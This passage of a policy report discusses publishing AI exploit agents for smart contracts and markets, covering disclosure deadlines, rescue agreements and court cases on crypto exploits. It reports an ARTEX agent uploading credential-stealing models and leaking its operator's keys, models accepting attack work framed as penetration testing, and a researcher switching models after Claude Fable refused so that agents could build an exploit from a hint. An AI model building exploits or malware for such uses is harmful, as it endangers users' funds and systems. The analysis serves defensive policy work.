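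These results help defenders when a thief runs the agent, but the same traps endanger legitimate users of trading agents. If the agent can use the keys to a user's wallet, a trap could take the whole balance, and no bank can reverse a blockchain payment. A developer can limit the loss by keeping the keys outside the agent's reach and capping each payment.

An agent can harm its operator even when nobody has set a trap for it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes a case that the security company JFrog investigated. An ARTEX agent uploaded fake AI models containing password-stealing code to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The first test of this code ran on the agent's own machine and posted the operator's access key and database password online. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's projects the same day, and JFrog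 found no sign of other victims.

### What a code host can remove

Hugging Face had an easy decision because the uploads attacked anyone who opened them. The decision is harder for a host when the software works as described and some users commit crimes with it. ARTEX's developer, not GitHub, took down the original.

GitHub had faced a similar question in March 2021, when it removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had released a patch about a week earlier, but many servers still lacked it and attackers were breaking into them. Critics accused GitHub of protecting a product of its owner, Microsoft, and pointed out that it hosted similar code for attacks on other companies' software.

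After public consultation, GitHub adopted a new policy in June 2021 that explicitly allows research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, including tools that have both defensive and harmful uses. The policy forbids using GitHub itself to support an active attack, for instance by storing malware there for infected computers to download. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict a particular copy, usually by requiring visitors to sign in. It treats full removal as a last resort, and owners can appeal.

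GitHub's policy works fairly well for a demonstration of one flaw, because the danger falls as people install the patch, but less well for a ready-to-run agent. An attacker who has downloaded the agent can use it for months without returning to GitHub, and it may become more dangerous as models improve. The policy also focuses on technical harm, such as lost data or systems that stop working. A bot that manipulates a thinly traded market may cause neither, so GitHub would have to rely on its general ban on unlawful use and judge market conduct that even regulators disagree about.

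Removing an agent also has a limited effect, because forks stay online and people can upload copies to other sites. Removal would probably help most in the first days after a release, before there are many copies, but the host has the least evidence of misuse then.

### Releasing less, or to fewer people

Some developers restrict the release instead of trying to withdraw it later. A delay like the one Xiao and colleagues planned for the SCONE-bench harness gives outsiders time to object and contract owners some warning. But if everyone then gets the harness on the same day, defenders have no head start in using it. Giving it to contract owners and auditors during the delay, with enough time to scan their code and fix what they found, would help them more.

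EVMbench limits the targets to old flaws on an isolated blockchain, so running the benchmark as designed can't take anyone's money. That is a much stronger protection than a request not to cause harm, but an agent improved on the benchmark can still be used against targets outside that blockchain.

AI companies can also choose who can use a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, and it can cut off any that misuse the model. ARTEX's developer could not cut off the people who had copied it.

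The drawback of this control is that a company decides who counts as a defender. Large software makers are easy to identify and have staff to apply for access. An honest but anonymous developer of a small smart contract may have no way to prove their good intentions, even though small projects are the least able to pay for an audit.

Limits on access to the strongest models also do little to prevent attacks that use a harness that works with weaker ones. The attack on a South Korean bank, for example, did not require Mythos Preview. According to the FBI, the most common models on the ARTEX systems that investigators could tie to attackers were from the DeepSeek Flash family. These models were cheap and capable enough, and they showed no obvious resistance when the user described the work as penetration testing.

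For smart contracts, a developer could offer the agent as a service instead of publishing it. Owners would prove that they control a contract, for example by signing a message with the account that created it, and receive a description of any flaw without a working exploit. Small projects could use the service without a reputation or a large budget. However, it would exclude white-hats who scan other people's contracts, and attackers would want its records, which would list unfixed flaws. It also wouldn't work for arbitrage or thin markets, where no single owner could request a scan or fix what it found.

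## Disclosure rules in security research and how well they fit

Security researchers have argued for decades about when to publish a flaw that attackers could use. The usual practice today is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then the public after a fix or a deadline. This works best for a single flaw in software that a known company maintains. An exploit agent can find many flaws, and some may be in systems that nobody maintains.

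### From report to publication

The finder first sends the software's vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks it and writes a fix. The finder publishes the details once the fix is available or the deadline has passed. If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can ask for help from a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center's staff check the report and try to contact the vendor, but they decline some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time.

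The security company Wiz went through these steps after using AI models to find flaws in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other websites. According to the timeline reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Wiz found the first flaw on August 19, 2026, and reported to PHP's security team on August 24. The team acknowledged the reports on September 21 and released fixes on October 21, and Wiz published its findings the same day. Willison noted at the time that exploits had been circulating since the night before because of a leak in the disclosure process.

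Since October 2000, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* has been to publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. Until November 2026, it also waited 30 days after a fix before publishing, so that users had time to install it. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team was dropping this wait and would shorten the 90-day deadline in two steps.

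Three days later, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). OpenAI sets no deadlines. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if it can't reach the vendor or the vendor doesn't act.

| Organization | Deadline | Main exceptions |
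|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, now | 90 days | Flaws under attack or already public, a vendor's request to publish, rare hardware cases |
| Project Zero, from February 2, 2027 | 60 days | The same |
| Project Zero, from January 3, 2028 | 30 days | The same |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner if attackers are using the flaw, later if the fix means changing a standard |
| Anthropic, for reports from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for severe flaws, 45 for others | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw, 14 extra days for a vendor making progress |
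| OpenAI | None | |

In the PHP case, a 30-day deadline would have expired on September 23, two days after the team acknowledged the reports and four weeks before it released the fixes. A 60-day deadline would have expired two days after the release. But the team might have worked faster with a deadline approaching.

Google Project Zero (2019) believes that deadlines make vendors fix flaws faster. Before it set them, many fixes took more than six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5 percent of 2,131 flaws within the deadline, and one vendor had become 40 percent faster over seven years. These figures lack a comparison group, however, and Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline.

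Two other arrangements let one side control the timing. In full disclosure, the finder publishes immediately, without giving the vendor time to fix the flaw first. In a bug bounty program, the company running it often decides when the finder may talk about a flaw. For example, Anthropic asks participants in its bounty program not to disclose anything until it gives written permission.

### Whether publication leads to more attacks

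Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that finders published immediately with flaws they first reported privately. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which monitor networks for signs of attack, at 960 firms. Attacks on the immediately published flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. They also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. On the LSE's business blog, Ransbotham and Mitra say the earlier end indicates that firms also deployed countermeasures sooner, so the results don't necessarily favor private reporting.

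Finders choose how to disclose a flaw, which makes the comparison less reliable. Someone may publish immediately because attackers are already using the flaw, in which case the attacks would have come early anyway. Attacks are also easier to detect once their details are public, so part of the difference may come from better detection.

The most reassuring result, that the total number of attacks did not change, probably doesn't apply to smart contracts. Attackers moved on because firms had protected themselves. Nobody can patch an unchangeable contract, and the first successful attack may take everything in it, so giving attackers an earlier start does much more harm. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that immediate publication had a larger effect when many flaws came out at once, which is worrying now that AI models report thousands of them.

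Their study compared ways of announcing a flaw. Publishing working exploit code is a separate and much rarer step. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164. About 4.1 percent of flaws had such code within a year. The median delay was two days, but the mean was 91 because some code appeared very late. The paper didn't count attacks, but its results show why the effect of exploit code is hard to measure. People were somewhat more likely to publish code for severe flaws, which attackers would probably have preferred anyway.

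For *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When exploit code came out before a patch, attackers gained an average advantage of 47 days, and the code did not make companies fix the flaw more urgently. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, which covers several hundred organizations, reports that defenders are ahead most of the time when the patch comes first.

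Bellis, writing for Kenna, which sells software for managing such flaws, acknowledges in *How security teams can prevent a 47-day patching handicap* that exploits seldom come out before patches. Exploit code may also come out first because the flaw is unusually hard to fix, so publication may not have caused the whole 47-day handicap. The order still matters for exploit agents, because when an agent finds an unknown flaw and writes the exploit, the exploit exists before anyone has started on a patch.

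Project Zero has long published sample exploit code with its reports. It argues that attackers can rarely use this code without substantial further work, while defenders can use it to test their protections. Current models can do much of that further work. The argument never applied to a ready-to-run agent, since its developer has already done that work.

### From a hint to an attack

Coordinated disclosure requires a flaw to stay secret until somebody has written a fix. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argued that even a hint can now end the secrecy. Someone had privately reported a flaw in an OCaml web library on August 11. The maintainers posted a proposed fix for public discussion on August 14 and released it on August 20, according to CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026). Within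 about ten minutes of the public discussion, Madhavapeddy's website received requests testing for the flaw, according to Willison.

Madhavapeddy then gave his own agents a rough idea of the problem, and they found the exploit. He had to switch to DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable refused. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue seems enough" for attackers.

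The ten-minute figure comes from one website, and scanners constantly send similar requests to websites, so the timing may have been a coincidence. The experiment with the agents is better evidence. Silvanovich has reached a similar view and now assumes attackers need no time to turn a patch into an exploit, so Project Zero no longer waits 30 days after a fix to publish details. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before it publishes full technical details. If Silvanovich is right, that wait mainly keeps information from defenders, because attackers can get it from the patch.

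Other people are also more likely to find the same flaw independently. An earlier report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart found this to be rare, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Anthropic now says it happens more often as models improve. One economic example is a payment-system flaw that let shoppers buy $5,000 items for free. Eleven people reported it within six weeks, according to a secondhand account in Black & White Path's *Why the 90‑Day Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Is Effectively Dead*.

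Shorter deadlines follow from this, but they don't give maintainers more time. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, wrote on Hacker News that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the latest month. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. Project Zero is shortening its deadline gradually because vendors warned that some of them might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), written for the software company Red Hat, argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust.

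If hints are dangerous, even a warning without details can cause harm. Since July 2025, Project Zero has publicly named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor. Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers." That description is reasonable for an operating system with millions of lines of code. But a smart contract is usually far smaller, and an agent can search one for about a dollar, so naming the contract may be all the help an attacker needs.

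### When nobody can receive the report

Coordinated disclosure suits some economic weaknesses much better than others, depending on who could act on a report.

| Weakness | Who could act | What a publication deadline would do |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken price in a shop | The retailer, within minutes | Very little, because the retailer already wants to fix it |
| Bad settlement rule on an exchange | The exchange | Put pressure on the exchange, as with ordinary software |
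| Flaw in a contract that an administrator can replace | The administrator | Add some pressure, though a thief may not wait |
| Flaw in an unchangeable contract | Depositors, by withdrawing | Warn depositors and thieves at the same moment |
| Thin market | Nobody in particular | Nothing, because traders can already see it |

Even an administrator who can replace the code has to do it in public, which a software company doesn't, so anyone can compare the new code with the old. If other projects have copied the old code, thieves can learn from the repair how to rob them. The administrator would do better to pause the contract first, if it has a pause function, and to warn the other projects privately before publishing the repair.

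The two flaws that Xiao and colleagues' agents found in their scan of new contracts show what can happen when there is no one to report to. The first was in a token contract. The researchers wrote to the developers at an address in the source code and got no answer. They then began planning a rescue with the Security Alliance (SEAL), a nonprofit that handles crypto emergencies. Before SEAL acted, an anonymous white-hat rescued all the money. The white-hat may have found the flaw independently or heard about it from someone involved in the planned rescue.

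The second flaw was in a service for launching tokens, and Xiao and colleagues found no way to contact its developer. A thief exploited it four days after the agents found it, which is less than the seven days Anthropic allows for flaws already under attack. Two cases are too few to show how quickly thieves usually find such flaws, but in both, waiting 30 days for an answer would have been too long.

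Publishing the second flaw immediately would have been no better, because thieves would probably have seen the warning and the developer might never have seen it. The only useful options were to move the money before thieves could, which may be illegal, or to find someone with permission to move it.

### Emergency groups and rescue agreements

Security Alliance (SEAL) runs a volunteer hotline called SEAL 911. When it introduced the service, SEAL invited users, developers and researchers to ask for urgent advice, including help with disclosing a critical flaw (Security Alliance, 2024). It now reports more than 3,300 emergencies, an average response time of under 30 minutes and more than $180 million in protected funds. That is roughly $55,000 per emergency, although a few large cases probably account for much of the total. In one of them, a SEAL volunteer helped respond to a theft from Loopscale,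 and $5.8 million was returned (Ethereum Foundation, 2026).

For a small contract with no reachable developer, SEAL can play the role that CERT/CC plays for ordinary software. But while CERT/CC only has to contact a vendor and publish a warning, SEAL may have to find someone able and willing to take the contract's money before a thief does.

Many white-hats hesitate to take other people's money, even to return it, because doing so can bring legal trouble. SEAL responded with a standard agreement called Safe Harbor, which DL News traces to the Nomad theft of 2022. A project that adopts it gives white-hats permission in advance. They must return the money within 72 hours, and they receive 10 percent of it, up to $1 million. The project chooses which contracts the agreement covers and whether rescuers must prove their identity. According to Security Alliance's *Whitehat Safe Harbor*, the permission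 also covers MEV bots that get ahead of a thief. Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor* lists 29 projects that have adopted the agreement, with more than $20 billion in assets between them.

The agreement doesn't cover the most likely situation for someone running an exploit agent, which is that the agent finds a flaw nobody is attacking. In that situation, the owner has to report the flaw and hope the project acts in time. According to DL News, the agreement applies only when an attack is under way or imminent, and only to rescuers who didn't start the attack. These limits are sensible, since without them anyone could drain a contract and ask for the reward. They would have excluded the people who took $320 million from Liquid Network and kept about $47 million. A rescuer who met the conditions would have received only $1 million for saving the $320 million.

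Somebody also has to adopt the agreement before an attack. ENS, a naming service for Ethereum, adopted it by a vote. *Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement*, the proposal by samczsun, dickson and Alexu, argued that normal procedures are too slow during an attack. A project without a single owner can therefore use Safe Harbor if its members are still organized enough to vote, but an abandoned contract has no one to propose adoption.

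### Thousands of flaws at once

Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software shows how coordinated disclosure works when there are thousands of flaws to report. By November 2, 2026, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, some without an outside check, up from the 1,596 listed in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087, or about one in eight. That share should rise, since many of the reports were recent, but the need for human review limited how many Anthropic could send.

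Large numbers of findings also make deadlines hard to enforce. Earlier in the year VulnCheck, a security company, pointed out that Anthropic hadn't published ten findings that had passed its 90-day deadline. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it still hadn't published some severe flaws after 90 days, and gave the maintainers 30 more days. Publishing a large number of unfixed flaws would help attackers, but vendors have less reason to hurry if they don't expect the finder to publish.

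Anthropic at least knows which flaws it has found and whom to tell about them, but the developer of a published agent doesn't know this about the flaws users will find with it. Because users will keep finding new ones, there is no single fix to wait for.

Current proposals mainly concern how to manage the reports. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to human review, to suggesting fixes where possible, and to agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. If the same flaw affects many projects, Anthropic aims to warn all of them before publishing, which would suit smart contracts that share copied code. It also offers maintainers of critical projects a free scanning service that sends them findings directly. Silvanovich prefers a fixed deadline that computers can apply automatically, because Project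 Zero can't negotiate over each flaw now that it finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year.

Anthropic and Silvanovich also disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Anthropic sets a shorter deadline for severe flaws, while Silvanovich objects that a flaw's severity affects the damage but not the chance that attackers will find it. That may be true of ordinary software, but thieves have good reason to search the smart contracts that hold the most money first. Anthropic's approach fits those contracts better because the amount at risk affects both the damage and the likelihood of an attack.

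Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, a code computed from the text that doesn't reveal its contents. Once the details are public, anyone can check that they match the hash. White-hats could do the same to show that they had documented a flaw before a theft, without telling thieves which contract to look at.

None of these policies covers the release of an agent, but a developer could adapt them. Before publishing, the developer could scan existing contracts, warn the owners who can be found, and ask SEAL about the rest. The scan would protect only contracts that already existed, and only from flaws that current models can find, so the developer would have to keep scanning after the release.

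The model fees for this could be low. Of 9.4 million contracts created on one blockchain over six months, Xiao and colleagues found only 2,849 that had public source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available in the markets for their tokens. That is about 16 new contracts a day, which would cost roughly $19 a day to scan at $1.22 each. Finding enough people to check the results and carry out rescues would be harder. SEAL's volunteers and staff dealt with 60 incidents in one week in November 2026, before any such program had added to their work.

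## What courts and regulators have decided

People who run an exploit agent and people who publish one face different legal risks. Prosecutors can use laws much older than AI agents to charge someone who runs an agent to place trades or take money. Someone who just shares the code is usually liable only for helping another person break the law. American prosecutors have charged several people who exploited blockchain systems themselves. The best-known cases against software authors involve an ordinary trading program and a service for hiding payments.

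### What the authorities have to prove about a user

The same trade can be legal under one law and illegal under another, often because the laws differ in the intent they require.

| Law | What the authorities must show | What the trader must have intended |
|---|---|---|
| US commodities law, price manipulation | The trader could influence the price and caused an artificial one | To cause an artificial price |
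| US commodities law, spoofing | The trader placed an order while planning to cancel it before anyone filled it | To cancel the order |
| US securities law, manipulative trading | A series of trades moved the price or made the market look active | To get other people to buy or sell |
| US commodities and securities law, deceptive schemes | The trader used deception or manipulation in connection with a trade | To deceive, though recklessness is enough in civil cases |
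| US wire fraud | The person tried to get money or property through a false statement that mattered | To defraud |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation and crypto-asset regulation (MiCA) | A trade or other act gave a false signal or set an artificial price, or was likely to | Nothing in particular, but a legitimate reason can be a defense |

Suppose a user tells an agent only to make as much money as possible, and the agent pushes up a price in a thin market to collect on a loan elsewhere. An American prosecutor charging price manipulation must prove that the user wanted an artificial price, which is hard if the user never read the agent's plans. Recklessness would be easier to prove, for example if the user had already seen the agent do this and left it running. A European regulator can act without proving either, although criminal penalties for market abuse generally require intent.

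The American rules also depend on what was traded, because some cover commodities and others cover securities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Convicted of $300M Securities Price Manipulation and Wire Fraud Cryptocurrency Conspiracy* announced the first trial conviction for manipulating the price of a cryptocurrency treated as a security. MiCA's ban on manipulation, which took effect at the end of 2024, avoids much of this problem because it covers any crypto-asset admitted to trading on an EU platform, even if the suspicious trade took place elsewhere.

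### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a decentralized finance service that let people borrow against their holdings. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of the service's token, MNGO, then used his position in the token as collateral to withdraw about $110 million of other users' crypto. Eisenberg said this was a legal trading strategy. In 2024 a Manhattan jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

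Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three of Eisenberg's convictions in May 2025, vacating the two commodities convictions and acquitting him of wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

The commodities convictions failed because prosecutors had held the trial in the wrong place. Their two links to the New York district were that a vendor's staff in Manhattan had helped identify the manipulation and that an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the judge considered neither to be an essential part of the crime. The venue ruling did not decide whether the trading was lawful. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may retry a defendant after a mistake about venue, so they could in principle bring the manipulation charges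 again in another district.

The wire fraud charge also failed on venue, and Subramanian found that Eisenberg hadn't told Mango anything false. The service automatically and correctly measured the market value of the collateral. Prosecutors argued that pressing the "borrow" button implied a promise to repay. The judge answered that Mango had no terms of service and that the button could just as well have been labeled something else, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

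Eisenberg's case is the most successful use so far of the defense that the code permitted the conduct, but the defense did not cover all of his trades. He had also pushed up MNGO's price on other exchanges, and WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge assessed those trades by their effect on the wider market, where Mango's code was no excuse. The defense has the same weakness for an agent that moves a price in one market to profit in another.

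Prosecutors appealed the acquittal and filed their arguments that December. They argue that the judge was wrong to treat "borrow" as an empty label, because Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid the loan. They also compare Mango's software to the programs that banks use to approve loans, and note that people could pause the service and did so after the theft. Because a jury had convicted Eisenberg, an appeals court could restore the verdict without another trial, but it would have to reject the judge's conclusions on both venue and fraud.

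### The brothers who trapped sandwich bots

Prosecutors accused the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of taking $25 million from sandwich bots in April 2023. The charges were wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to launder money. A jury deadlocked in November 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges on November 16, 2026.

The brothers had placed eight transactions as bait. When the bots responded, the brothers sent false data to a relay, a service that passes proposed blocks to validators. The relay didn't check the data, and it let the brothers see the bots' trades early enough to replace some of them. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) quotes the judge's finding that the false data "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". A false statement counts as wire fraud only if it is capable of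 influencing somebody's decision, so the false data didn't qualify.

That reasoning could help many users of exploit agents. Missing checks are a common software flaw, and under Clarke's approach, false data that the software ignores can't support a fraud charge. This particular law would then give less protection to people who build systems with fewer checks.

Clarke also relied on where the trades took place, describing Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her remark that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct." The same conduct on a stock exchange might therefore have led to a different result. She said she wasn't deciding whether the conduct was right or whether it broke laws that prosecutors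 hadn't charged, and she didn't rule on whether the bots' own sandwich trades were legal.

Prosecutors almost certainly can't appeal. In 1977 the Supreme Court barred appeals against acquittals that follow a deadlocked jury, because a reversal would mean a second trial. No higher court will review Clarke's reasoning in this case, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

An appeals court has made it harder to treat unfair conduct as fraud. A jury had convicted Nathaniel Chastain, a former employee of the NFT marketplace OpenSea, of wire fraud for trading on advance knowledge of which NFTs the site would feature. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the trial judge had let jurors convict if the conduct departed from "traditional notions of fundamental honesty and fair play", even if the information had no commercial value to OpenSea. The appeals court threw out the conviction in 2025 because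 the wire fraud law protects money and property, not fairness in business.

Operators may respond to the Mango and MEV rulings by adding terms of service that forbid exploits. *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), an alert from the law firm Cahill, explains why this may not work against agents. Such terms usually take effect when a person visits a website or clicks "I agree", and an agent can do both without its owner knowing. An owner who has never seen the terms could argue that they don't apply.

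### A charge that doesn't require a lie

Prosecutors have had more success with computer fraud charges. In October 2026 a Manhattan jury convicted Jonathan Spalletta of computer fraud and money laundering for draining Uranium Finance, a DeFi exchange, twice in April 2021. The first theft took about $1.4 million. The second took $53.3 million and forced the exchange to close. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that the jury deliberated for about two hours.

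Spalletta made a similar defense. Before the trial he told the judge that he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. In closing arguments, his lawyer told the jury that the withdrawals hadn't damaged the exchange (Law360, *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*). Damage matters because one form of computer fraud is deliberately impairing a program, a system or its data. That offense doesn't require anyone to have believed a false statement, so the gap that freed the Peraire-Buenos didn't help Spalletta.

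Spalletta's own words may also have hurt him. McClallen (2026), in *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist*, quotes a message in which he told someone, "I did a crypto heist". A user's instructions to an agent could be just as damaging in court if they are saved in a log.

An earlier case ended in a guilty plea, so the law was not tested at trial. Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer who attacked two exchanges, admitted computer fraud in December 2023 and agreed to forfeit more than $12.3 million. The US attorney described his arrest as the first over an attack on a smart contract (IRS, 2023).

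| Defendant | Main charges | Outcome | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg | Commodities fraud and manipulation, wire fraud | Two convictions vacated, acquittal on the third, government appeal | Whether the trading was illegal manipulation |
| Peraire-Bueno brothers | Wire fraud, two conspiracies | Acquitted on all counts | Whether another charge would have fitted |
| Spalletta | Computer fraud, money laundering | Convicted on all counts | Whether appeals courts accept this use of the computer fraud law |
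| Ahmed | Computer fraud | Pleaded guilty | The same |

No appeals court has yet decided whether taking money from a flawed contract is computer fraud, so the four results conflict less than they seem to. A user who reads the two acquittals as permission would be taking a large risk.

Returning part of the money offers little protection from prosecution. According to The Record, Uranium agreed after the first theft that Spalletta could keep $386,000, more than a quarter of what he had taken, and would not be prosecuted if he returned the rest. Prosecutors charged him anyway and called the payment a sham bounty. A victim's promise not to sue doesn't prevent the government from bringing charges. The people who kept 15 percent of the bitcoin from Liquid Network may face the same risk.

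### Obvious price mistakes

American contract law generally lets a seller cancel a sale over a serious price mistake if the buyer had reason to know about it. English courts have refused to enforce such sales since at least 1939, when a buyer tried to hold a seller to an offer that mistakenly priced hare skins per pound instead of per piece.

A Singapore case shows what can count as knowing that a price is a mistake. In 2003 an online shop listed laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, which would have cost about S$106,000 instead of about S$6.2 million. The courts cancelled the sales, partly because messages between the buyers showed that they suspected a mistake. A user's instructions to an agent could serve as similar evidence.

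In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court ruled against a crypto exchange that had reversed trades made by a customer's program. A fault on the exchange, Quoine, had led B2C2's program to sell ether for about 250 times the market price. The judges looked at what the programmer knew, since the program itself couldn't know anything, and found that he hadn't written it to exploit other people's mistakes. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules but is harder to apply to a language model, which may choose a strategy that neither its programmer nor its user expected.

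Under many shops' terms, a contract exists only once the shop confirms or ships the order, so the shop can refuse an order without proving that the buyer knew the price was a mistake. Stock exchanges have rules for cancelling trades at clearly mistaken prices. Usually nobody can reverse a completed trade on a decentralized exchange, so the person who made the mistake has to find the other trader and sue.

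### When the author of the software is liable

Helping someone commit a federal crime in the United States is a crime only if the helper intends the crime to succeed. Knowing that some strangers will misuse a product is usually not enough. The Supreme Court took a similar view of civil liability in 2023, when it rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist attack by offering its ordinary services to everyone, including terrorists.

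Jitesh Thakkar's case shows how hard it can be to prove intent. Thakkar's company wrote a custom program for Navinder Sarao, a British futures trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. One function kept Sarao's orders at the back of the queue, where they were least likely to be filled. Prosecutors said Thakkar must have understood its purpose. At the trial in 2019, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy and the jury deadlocked on the charges of aiding Sarao, which prosecutors then dropped. Thakkar's company later settled a civil case with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator.

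Roman Storm helped create Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mix people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Thieves used it heavily, and Spalletta was one of them. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, on a theory that required proof that he knew criminals were moving money through it. The jury couldn't agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

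| | Thakkar | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knew what the program did, but disputed knowing why Sarao wanted it | Prosecutors presented evidence that he knew thieves were using the service |
| Custom work | Wrote it for one customer | Built it for the public |
| Continuing control | Little after delivery | Could not change the main contracts, but helped run the website |
| Money | A fee for the work | Held tokens whose value depended on the service |
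| Criminal result | No conviction | Convicted on one of three charges |

Custom work alone wasn't enough to convict Thakkar, but it gives prosecutors a better case than a general release does, because the developer deals with a particular user and may learn what that user is planning. The developer of a free agent usually doesn't know who has downloaded it, though that can change after the release. If someone asks on the project's discussion page for help emptying another person's contract, giving that help is much closer to aiding a crime than publishing the code was.

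Whether someone keeps control of the software seems to matter most. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that in September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated a mixing service rather than just writing software for one. By contrast, nobody controls Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the government couldn't impose sanctions on them because they weren't anybody's property. Basis Desk's *Smart Contracts, Privacy Tools and Sanctions Law Explained* (2026) notes that the ruling covers contracts without administrator keys. The ruling concerned the power to impose sanctions, so it doesn't protect a developer from criminal charges.

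A developer who offers an exploit agent as a service can check who owns a contract and cut off thieves, but having continuing control and learning about misuse may also increase the developer's legal risk. This creates an incentive to publish the code and give up control, which may leave the public less safe.

American policy has moved in developers' favor since Storm's trial. Later in August 2025 a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without bad intent isn't a crime, and that the department wouldn't bring new charges under the provision used against Storm when software is truly decentralized and nobody else controls users' money. Prosecutors can change that policy. The version of the CLARITY Act that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025 would also keep developers who don't control customers' funds from being treated as money transmitters. Neither measure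 was written for exploit agents, and an agent that steals raises the question of aiding theft, which is separate from money transmission licensing.

Other countries can be stricter. A Dutch court convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years, rejecting the argument that the software ran without him. He appealed. British law makes it a crime to supply a hacking tool in the belief that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer offense. That belief is easier to prove than a wish for the offense to succeed. An EU directive requires member countries to punish the distribution of programs designed mainly for such offenses, but only if the distributor intends that use. Neither rule would cover an arbitrage bot, but one or both might cover an agent designed to drain contracts.

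Victims could also sue the publisher. Variant's *Liability Considerations for Agent Developers in Crypto*, from an investment firm's legal blog, discusses a doctrine that often prevents negligence claims for purely financial losses. This gives publishers substantial protection, since most losses from an exploit agent are purely financial. The disclaimer in an open-source license adds less protection because the people who lose money to the agent never accepted the license.

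### Whether code is protected speech

American courts accept that source code can be speech, but they allow the government to regulate what code does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges agreed that the program expressed ideas to people who could read it, but they allowed the ban because it targeted the program's ability to unlock discs.

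A trading case from the year before is even closer to the subject. The CFTC had sued the sellers of Recurrence, a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers argued that requiring them to register as trading advisors violated their freedom of speech. The court disagreed because the sellers had told customers to follow the signals without using their own judgment. An agent that places its own orders leaves even less to the user's judgment. A paper describing the agent's strategy would have much stronger protection than the agent itself.

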